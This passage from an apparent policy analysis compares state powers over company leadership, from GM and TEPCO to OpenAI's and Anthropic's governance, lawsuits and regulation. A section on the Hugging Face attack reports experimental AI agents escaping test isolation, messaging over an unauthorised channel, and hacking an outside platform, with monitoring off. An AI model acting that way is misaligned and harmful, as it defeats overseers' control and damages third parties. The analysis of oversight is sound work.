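The government had no power to dismiss Wagoner, but GM needed its money. On 30 March the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration New Path to Viability for GM & Chrysler* (2009) announced that GM's plan had failed, that Wagoner was leaving and that GM would get enough cash for 60 days. His deputy, Fritz Henderson, took over. Rattner had considered looking for an outsider but doubted he could recruit a first-rate one during a crisis.

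Any large lender might have made the demand that forced Wagoner out. But it was unclear whether Congress had authorised the government to lend to a carmaker, which is not obviously a financial institution. The Congressional Oversight Panel reported considerable debate on the point. The bankruptcy courts never settled it, because they held that the objectors had no standing or that the question was moot.

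Obama said the government had "no intention of running GM", according to The White House's *President Obama on Stabilizing the Auto Industry* (2009). After GM went through bankruptcy that summer, the Treasury owned 61% of the new company and chose ten of its thirteen directors. It called its approach "hands off" and let the board decide matters such as when to sell shares to the public, but not who would hold the top jobs. The Detroit News' *Rattner's memoir opens curtain on auto bailouts* reports that Rattner secretly forced out GM's chairman, Kent Kresa, in June 2009 and offered the top job to Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan.

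Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Steven Rattner* reports that Rattner later defended the choice of new leaders, saying "the jockey is as important as the horse". Jeremy Anwyl, who ran the car website Edmunds, called Wagoner's removal "political theater" to make the loans acceptable to taxpayers. 6abc reported that Wagoner had already cut the American workforce from 177,000 to about 92,000 and negotiated a landmark deal with the union on retirees' health care.

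GM's survival doesn't show who was right about Wagoner, because the bankruptcy also wiped out the old shareholders, reduced GM's debts and cut its labour costs, with about $30 billion in government support. In total the government put nearly $50 billion into GM and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

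### Tokyo Electric Power after Fukushima

Unlike GM, whose problem was money, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) needed rescuing because of a nuclear accident. Three reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. The company owed trillions of yen for compensation and cleanup and was paying much more for fuel to replace the lost nuclear power, according to The Fiscal Times' *Japan to take over Tepco after Fukushima disaster*.

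In February 2012 Japan's industry minister, Yukio Edano, told TEPCO's president that the state's voting rights had to be in proportion to the money it put in, according to a briefing by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. On 31 July a state-backed fund paid ¥1 trillion (about $12.8 billion) for 50.11% of the votes. AFP's *TEPCO receives $12.8 billion public bailout* (2012) reports that the fund could increase this to 75.84% if TEPCO failed to reform. A majority was enough to choose the directors. With more than two-thirds, the state could also approve decisions such as a merger without any other shareholder's support.

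TEPCO changed its leaders in June, just before the money arrived. Kazuhiko Shimokobe, who had headed the state fund's steering committee, replaced Tsunehisa Katsumata as chairman. Naomi Hirose replaced Toshio Nishizawa as president. Hirose was already a managing director and deputy head of the Fukushima response division, as World Nuclear News' *Utilities reject calls to abandon nuclear* reports, so the government relied on an insider to run the company under a chairman from the state fund.

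At the same shareholders' meeting, investors rejected a proposal to scrap TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest nuclear plant, according to Reuters' *Tepco shareholders OK $12.6 billion government injection*. Restarting the plant's reactors would save TEPCO a lot of money on fuel, so the state, now the majority owner, had a financial interest in a restart. It also had to decide, as the regulator, whether a restart was safe.

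In April 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which made a restart impossible. A worker had used a colleague's pass to enter a control room, and equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023.

By 2021 the state had controlled TEPCO for almost nine years, long enough to replace any senior manager it distrusted. The company's security failures did not involve a reactor, but they showed that staff did not always follow rules or get broken equipment fixed. Changing the owner and the senior managers had clearly not been enough. TEPCO might have done even worse under private control, but studies comparing public and private operators are better evidence on that than one company's record. More encouragingly, one part of the state stopped a plant from operating even though another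 part stood to gain from it.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The American government got special rights in U.S. Steel through a golden share, without investing in the company. According to TribLive, Japan's Nippon Steel offered the golden share and larger investments because Washington might permanently block its purchase of U.S. Steel. The purchase closed in June 2025.

The golden share in U.S. Steel lets the president appoint and remove one director and veto certain decisions. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) lists some of these decisions. The company needs consent to cut employees' base salaries before the end of 2030, to delay $10.8 billion of promised investment or to buy an American competitor. The veto also protects its Granite City steelworks through 2027.

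The known terms of the golden share in U.S. Steel give President Trump much less than the "total control" he claimed, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025). The company's board had seven members in July 2025, so one more director could easily be outvoted. S&P Global reports that the chief executive must be an American citizen, but no published term lets the president choose that person. The companies did not release the full national security agreement, so outsiders cannot check all of its terms.

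The rights are also unusually personal. The company's charter requires the consent of Trump or his designee while he is president, and of federal agencies afterwards (The Deep Dive, *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*). David McCall, head of the steelworkers' union, called this "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". In November 2025, Trump made David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, the government's director and let another official at the department exercise the vetoes (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel but not of the president, who can remove him.

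A golden share is in effect an override agreed in advance. If the government had held one in Eastmere that covered changes to the inspection schedule, the chief executive would have needed its approval to postpone the pipe inspection until September. But whoever drafted the charter years earlier would have had to think of including inspections. The vetoes listed for U.S. Steel protect jobs, investment and production, and would do little to stop unsafe production at a steelworks.

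### Why Intel's chief executive kept his job

On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. Trump had no power to remove him. Fifteen days later the US government agreed to take a stake of up to 9.9% in Intel, with Tan still in charge. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10 percent ownership stake* (2025) reports that Tan had agreed to the arrangement.

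According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government would pay the company about $8.9 billion from two existing subsidy programmes and receive up to 433 million shares. The stake came with no board seat or right to information. The shares carry votes, although the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had described them as non-voting. The government promised to vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, but it may vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously damage its relationship with Intel.

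This arrangement makes Tan's position safer. Suppose other shareholders tried to replace the directors who support him, and every shareholder voted. With 9.9% of the votes promised to the board's candidates, the challengers would need about 55% of the remaining shares instead of just over half. Intel told investors that the deal would reduce other stockholders' influence over the choice of directors.

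The terms can still affect what Intel's leaders decide. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy up to 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each. That would dilute the other owners' stakes, so the board has a reason to keep the business even though the government has no vote on selling it.

Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether Trump dropped his demand in exchange for the shares. The order of events is consistent with that, but he may instead have changed his mind about Tan. The voting agreement would not stop him from demanding another resignation, and the government still has much greater influence over Intel through regulation and subsidies.

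### China's special management shares

China has used much smaller stakes to put officials on the boards of technology companies. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that in 2016 the country's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered online news providers to adopt this "special management" system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

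A fund connected to China's internet regulator bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The fund appointed Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official. AsiaFundManagers reports that he has a say in the subsidiary's strategy, acquisitions and use of profits, and some control over content. In January 2023, another entity under the regulator's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which then appointed a director with the same name as one of the regulator's officials.

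A single director can't outvote two others, but he sees papers that a regulator would otherwise have to request, and his colleagues know that the agency behind him can punish the company. His influence therefore comes mostly from the regulator's other powers. *China's golden tech grab*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, suggests that the stake may also benefit the company if it makes trouble with regulators less likely. It also says that the state's internet investment fund has invested in more than 40 technology firms, mostly without special rights.

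The state's purpose at ByteDance and Alibaba was largely to control what people see online, not to prevent accidents. A safety regulator with a board seat could learn that a company planned to postpone an inspection before it did so. But if the regulator's director helped approve the postponement, it would be awkward for the regulator to punish the company later.

### What ownership adds to regulation

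| | State's stake | Rights over the board | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 61% after bankruptcy | Chose 10 of the 13 first directors | The chief executive left before the state owned the shares, and the chairman soon after |
| TEPCO | 50.11% of the votes | Could choose the directors | New chairman and president |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share | Appoints and removes one director | An official joined the board |
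| Intel | Up to 9.9% | Must normally vote for the board's nominees | The chief executive stayed |
| ByteDance subsidiary | 1% | Nominates one of three directors | An official joined the board |

Of these stakes, only a majority lets the government both remove a company's leaders and choose their successors. The government must still find a good leader who is willing to take the job, and then judge whether the company has become safer, and owning shares helps with neither. GM and TEPCO also badly needed money, whereas a profitable company would cost far more to take over and its directors would have little reason to agree.

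The state's interests may then conflict. Suppose it owns 61% of Eastmere, and the five-week inspection costs the company $280,000 a day, or about $9.8 million in total. The state's share of that is about $6 million. A minister who is counting on Eastmere's profits has a reason to hope the regulator will accept September. In theory, a government could be a more careful owner than private shareholders, because it would probably have to pay for much of the damage from a serious accident. But the accident might never happen, and the $6 million would show up in this year's accounts.

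A government can face this conflict without owning shares. Under agreements with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the American government receives a percentage of their sales of AI chips in China, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. The government also restricts exports of such chips for national security reasons, so it now loses revenue when it refuses a sale. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies raise a similar problem.

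Separating the owner from the regulator helps protect the regulator from pressure. In Japan, one public body held the shares in TEPCO and another kept its plant closed. The two roles are much closer in China, where the internet regulator is linked to the fund that buys the shares. The Congressional Oversight Panel suggested that the Treasury consider moving its GM and Chrysler shares into an independent trust, protected from political pressure. Trustees would have less reason to pressure a regulator. But they would also vote on the directors, so a government that had bought shares to choose a company's leaders would have to give up that choice.

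## What governments can do about the leadership of AI developers

No American regulator has to approve the chief executive of a frontier AI developer, and none can dismiss one. A government could buy shares, but shares bring less control than usual at two of the leading developers. A nonprofit foundation can choose the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a trust can choose most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A government that wants new leaders at either company has to persuade the body that chooses its directors or find a court willing to overrule that body.

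### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The directors controlled the whole enterprise, owed their duty to a charitable mission rather than to investors, and did not have to prove misconduct to anyone.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered him and any colleagues who followed him jobs in a new research unit. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, and investors also wanted him back. He returned once new directors had replaced three of the four who dismissed him. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. ABC News' *Judge says Elon Musk's claims of harm from OpenAI are a 'stretch'* recounts the episode in its report on a later lawsuit.

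A regulator might have avoided some of the directors' mistakes. The directors never published detailed reasons, while an agency removing a banker has to set out the alleged facts in writing. They also named two interim chief executives in three days. A prohibition would also have stopped Altman from running a rival laboratory at Microsoft, which was the employees' easiest alternative. But no order can make hundreds of researchers work for a leader they don't want. Eastmere's operators have few other reactors to go to, whereas several companies compete to hire AI researchers. A developer that loses most of its researchers will soon fall behind.

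### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders gave a group of trustees a special class of stock that lets them elect one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the powers of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors had no comparable legal power in 2023 and could only apply pressure. The trust's protection therefore depends partly on how many stockholders would side with a popular chief executive, which no public dispute has tested.

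Neither OpenAI's governance arrangement nor Anthropic's gives a government a vote, but charity law gives state attorneys general authority over OpenAI that they don't have over Anthropic. OpenAI's controlling body is a charity, and American states supervise charities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance.

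### What California obtained from OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan in court. This gave them leverage somewhat like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's when a reactor is closed, because OpenAI needed the change and they could delay it.

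OpenAI and California agreed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep special Class N shares. As long as the nonprofit holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create new shares that vote on directors. These rights do not depend on the size of the nonprofit's stake, which was about 26% of the company and worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

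Under the memorandum, when the for-profit's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not their shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can demand precautions, including a halt to a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

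The committee is a private body with the power to override. An equivalent committee at Eastmere could have refused to let the chief executive postpone the pipe inspection, and it would have had to decide without considering the lost electricity sales.

California's attorney general kept much less power. Some of the nonprofit's directors will meet his office twice a year, and the company's senior managers every quarter. He gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and he can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto the change, and directors do not need his approval, so the notice mainly gives him time to go to court. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

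### One set of directors, two boards

OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss the for-profit's directors, but the two boards have mostly the same members. California required that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching condition. OpenAI met it in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control. That brought the number of nonprofit-only directors to two out of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site that campaigns for stricter enforcement of the agreement.

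If the safety committee refused to approve a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's directors. But nine of the eleven people voting would be company directors deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The nonprofit could instead sue to enforce the committee's contract, but the same board would presumably have to authorise that. OpenAI promised California that these directors would receive annual training on their duties to each board. The training may remind them which duty comes first, but they would still be judging their own decision.

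The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had caused other delays. He said it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, calls this encouraging but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Part-time directors without staff learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

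Christiano's appointment gives the committee more expertise. He also attends the for-profit board as a non-voting observer, according to the Italian article *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of its systems to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The company would find it awkward to overrule a director who has said this publicly, because his resignation would be news. This gives him real influence, although it depends on one person.

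### What a court could do to the directors

If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California could ask a judge to order it to comply, for example by restoring the safety committee's right of approval. Removing a director would be harder. Section 5223 of the California Corporations Code lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and to bar that person from re-election. But the section applies to nonprofits incorporated in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about who sits on a board.

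Under section 225 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the Court of Chancery can remove a director only after a court has found that the director breached the duty of loyalty, or has convicted the director of a felony connected with the job. Removal then takes a second case, in which the Court of Chancery must find that the director acted in bad faith and that the corporation would suffer irreparable harm if the director stayed. The section lets the corporation or a stockholder bring this second case. It does not mention the attorney general, who would have to rely on a general authority to protect charities.

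Section 284 allows the attorney general to ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers and to appoint receivers to wind it up. A judge would be very reluctant to do that to a charity whose main asset is control of a company that millions of people use, and revocation would not settle who should run the company.

A breach of loyalty usually involves a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. It says that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally own shares in Cerebras. Owning shares in a supplier is not in itself a breach, so a court would ask whether the three men disclosed their interest and who approved the contract.

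Poor oversight of safety is an even weaker basis for removing directors, because those who tried to oversee it and failed have not acted in bad faith, as the ruling on Boeing's door plug showed.

If a judge removed Altman from the nonprofit's board, he would still be chief executive of the for-profit company. To dismiss him, the remaining nonprofit directors would have to appoint different people to the company's board, and those people would have to vote him out. Employees could respond by threatening to leave again.

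### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one, and intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped this isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

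Around 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private software. OpenAI realised about a week later that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

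Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, says there had been warnings as early as May, when a team noticed agents communicating. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber testing three days later. Its software for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

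Letting the tests continue resembles Eastmere's decision to postpone its inspection, although at Eastmere the chief executive gave the order. Before calling the attack a leadership failure, investigators would need to find out which senior people at OpenAI knew about the warnings, or why nobody told them. The safety committee may not have known either. Its clearest power is to stop a model's release, and these models caused the damage before OpenAI released them.

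### California's lawsuit of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena in October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not attacks on outsiders.

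The complaint accuses OpenAI's leaders of something close to mismanagement but does not name any of them as defendants. The defendants are the foundation, the for-profit company, and 100 unidentified parties whom the state may name later. The state is relying on its ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a considerable number of people, rather than on charity law. Both would also apply to Anthropic or any other developer. Neither requires Bonta to show that a director was disloyal, but he also isn't asking the court to remove one.

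California is suing OpenAI and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices the lawsuit challenges, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

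The penalties matter less than the court order. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents took over 17,000 separate actions against Hugging Face. Counting each action would bring the total to about $85 million, still small for a company worth hundreds of billions. An order about testing could cost OpenAI far more, because it might delay the company's next model.

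OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, says models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims in the days after he filed the lawsuit.

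California also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum also commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties. A state that would lose tax revenue if OpenAI slowed down has some of the same mixed motives as a government that owns shares. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that those motives don't always stop a state from acting.

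### Delaware, Alabama and Florida

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after joining other states in a letter demanding explanations from the company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to a 2 November report (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Delaware may matter more than its size suggests, because any attempt to remove OpenAI's directors would probably end up in its courts.

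Florida has sought the most extensive restrictions. In June it sued OpenAI and Altman after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting how safe or human it is.

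Approval by a third party would take one of the company's most important decisions away from its leaders. It would be like licensing each new model, but no legislature has set the standard and no agency has experience of applying it. The judge would have to decide who counts as independent and how safe a model must be. Britain's bank regulators still argue about the forms, even after years of working out what they expect of a finance chief.

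The Tom's Hardware article *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion covers five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. An order against Altman would not remove him from his post, but he could be held in contempt if he ignored it. Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside Florida, because the state law behind it provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state". OpenAI trains its models elsewhere, so a Florida judge might be able to control little beyond what the company sells in Florida.

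Uthmeier builds much of his case on the company's own warnings. The motion quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Pusateri said the company would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that rules should cover the whole industry. The pause weakens the argument that a court has to act urgently. But OpenAI's managers can end it whenever they are satisfied, and Florida wants someone else to make that decision.

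OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the dispute in October and mentioned no decision on the injunction.

### Holding developers to their own safety plans

California also has a law specifically for frontier developers, SB 53, which requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and allows penalties if they don't follow it. The state can therefore enforce the plan by comparing what the company did with what it promised, without needing to know the right way to test a model.

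The weakness is that the company writes the promise itself. OpenAI has had a detailed safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since before the restructuring. In May 2026 it published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this document a watered-down version of the framework. For example, the framework provides for outside experts to test the safeguards, while the new document says OpenAI "may" seek their input. The framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new document mostly covers models it has made available to others. The Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models, so the new document may not cover the kind of failure that started these investigations.

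A nuclear licence avoids this problem because the regulator sets the terms. A legislature could similarly list the commitments every plan must contain, including rules for testing unreleased models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government's most forceful intervention in an AI company's decisions in 2026 was an attempt to loosen the company's usage restrictions. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on permission for every lawful use. In February the Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would either compel supply under the Defense Production Act or designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an enemy into military systems.

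Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that his company's product was essential and the other implied that it was dangerous. He refused to give way. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon made the designation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned provisional measures, so neither settled whether the designations were lawful.

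The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the act could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. The answer might depend on whether the unrestricted model is the same product. Anthropic could have argued that it did not have to fill the order, because it had never supplied a version without those two limits. The government could have replied that the model was the same and only the contract differed.

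The government wanted Amodei to change one decision, and when he refused, it used its power as a customer to punish him. Nobody tried to remove him. Federal restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June likewise concerned a product, not the company's leaders. These cases show that the government is willing to override an AI developer. They provide little evidence about safety, because in the Pentagon dispute the company was defending limits on its technology that the state was trying to lift.

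### Washington's influence over company boards

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its committee breaks no law. Unlike the accord, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes penalties.

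OpenAI has a safety committee with contractual powers, but OpenAI still had the Hugging Face attack. A new committee at another company would have only the authority the board gave it, and the board would choose its members. It could still be useful, because directors who have to discuss a subject at every meeting will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told about it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could require a particular company to have such a committee. *OpenAI Report Card* says that in October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A similar investigation of Facebook led to a 2019 settlement, under which the company paid $5 billion and had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify each quarter that the company was complying,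 and could have faced personal penalties for certifying falsely.

The settlement left Zuckerberg in charge, but it gave him a personal duty somewhat like that of a British senior manager. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require the chief executive to certify that every test of a dangerous model was isolated and monitored. The commission would need a case strong enough to make the company agree, and its powers cover unfair or deceptive practices, not dangerous research in general.

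### Europe's power over the market

Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to take safety measures, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power does not depend on charity law, defence contracts or a company's promises.

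The European Commission's power to recall a model under the AI Act resembles the FAA's power to stop Boeing from delivering aircraft, but it puts less pressure on directors because an American developer can keep selling at home. The act does not let the Commission vet or remove anyone. The recall power also applies only once a company offers a model in Europe, so it may be no use against a model that escapes during testing in California.

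### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders has proposed that the public own 50% of AI companies, and reports have mentioned a public stake of 5% in OpenAI. At OpenAI, a 50% stake would give the government a claim on a great deal of money, but neither stake would give it any say over who runs the company unless the terms changed. Only the nonprofit's Class N shares elect directors, and the government would hold other shares.

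To get a vote on OpenAI's directors, the government would need the nonprofit to approve a new class of voting shares in writing or give up its Class N shares. Otherwise, it could ask Congress to change the company's structure by law. The nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint directors. At Anthropic, a trust would still choose most of the board, although a government with half the votes might help other stockholders change the trust's powers.

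The other difficulty with buying shares is the price. If the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so 5% would have cost $25 billion and half $250 billion. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a buyer would now pay roughly 50% more. By comparison, the US government invested nearly $50 billion in General Motors in total. Congress could try to take the shares without paying, but the companies would argue that the Constitution requires compensation.

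A small stake could still change a company's behaviour if it came with the right terms. For $25 billion, a government might ask for a seat on the safety committee and access to the committee's papers. Those rights would do more for safety than the shares. A government could also ask for the same rights in return for a large contract, without becoming an investor that profits when the company releases models sooner.

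### Who can do what

In late 2026, private bodies hold most of the powers over personnel at OpenAI and Anthropic, while public authorities mainly have powers over the companies' decisions.

| Power | Who has it | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new leaders | OpenAI's nonprofit board appoints the for-profit's directors. Anthropic's trust can choose most of its directors. No regulator has a say. | Special classes of shares |
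| Remove leaders | The companies' boards can dismiss their chief executives, and OpenAI's nonprofit can remove the for-profit's directors. | Delaware company law and OpenAI's Class N shares |
| | The Delaware Court of Chancery can remove a director. | Section 225, after a felony conviction or a finding of disloyalty |
| Override a decision | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its contract with the company |
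| | State courts, at an attorney general's request | Laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and OpenAI's memorandum with California |
| | The European Commission, for models on the European market | Article 93 of the AI Act |
| | The president, for orders that promote national defence | The Defense Production Act, untested against an AI developer's restrictions |
| Displace management | The Delaware Court of Chancery, at the attorney general's request | Section 284, after revoking the corporation's charter |
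| Own | A government that buys shares or receives them as a gift | Agreement with the company or an act of Congress, with no vote on OpenAI's directors under its present structure |

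## The argument for state power over leadership

Private bodies choose the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for giving a state that power, or at least the power to overrule those leaders, has five premises:

1. A failure at the firm would mostly harm outsiders, and the harm could exceed anything the firm could pay.
2. The firm's leaders largely determine how safe it is.
3. Its owners and directors will not correct a dangerous leader in time.
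4. Fines, lawsuits and technical rules are too slow or too weak to make up for that.
5. A decision that puts everyone at grave risk needs the consent of a public authority.

If all five premises are true, the argument goes, the state should be able to choose, remove or overrule the leaders of a safety-critical firm. But these are separate powers, and a premise that supports one may not support the others.

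### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if he can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this weakens the incentive to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 just like one that costs them $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

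Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion, and one of its projects has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the owners can lose only the company, so their own expected loss is $1 billion. If the project earned them $2 billion, it would look attractive to them, even though the expected harm is 25 times the profit.

In Shavell's model, *x* is what a firm spends on care and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause a loss of *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm that is indifferent to risk and has only *y* to lose minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. When *y* is much smaller than *L*, the firm spends too little on care.

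Suppose independent testing would halve the developer's 1% risk for $400 million, and moving the work to isolated computers would then cut it to 0.1% for another $3 billion. Testing would save the owners an expected $500 million, so they would pay for it. Isolation would save them only $400 million, so they wouldn't pay for it, even though it would prevent $20 billion of expected harm.

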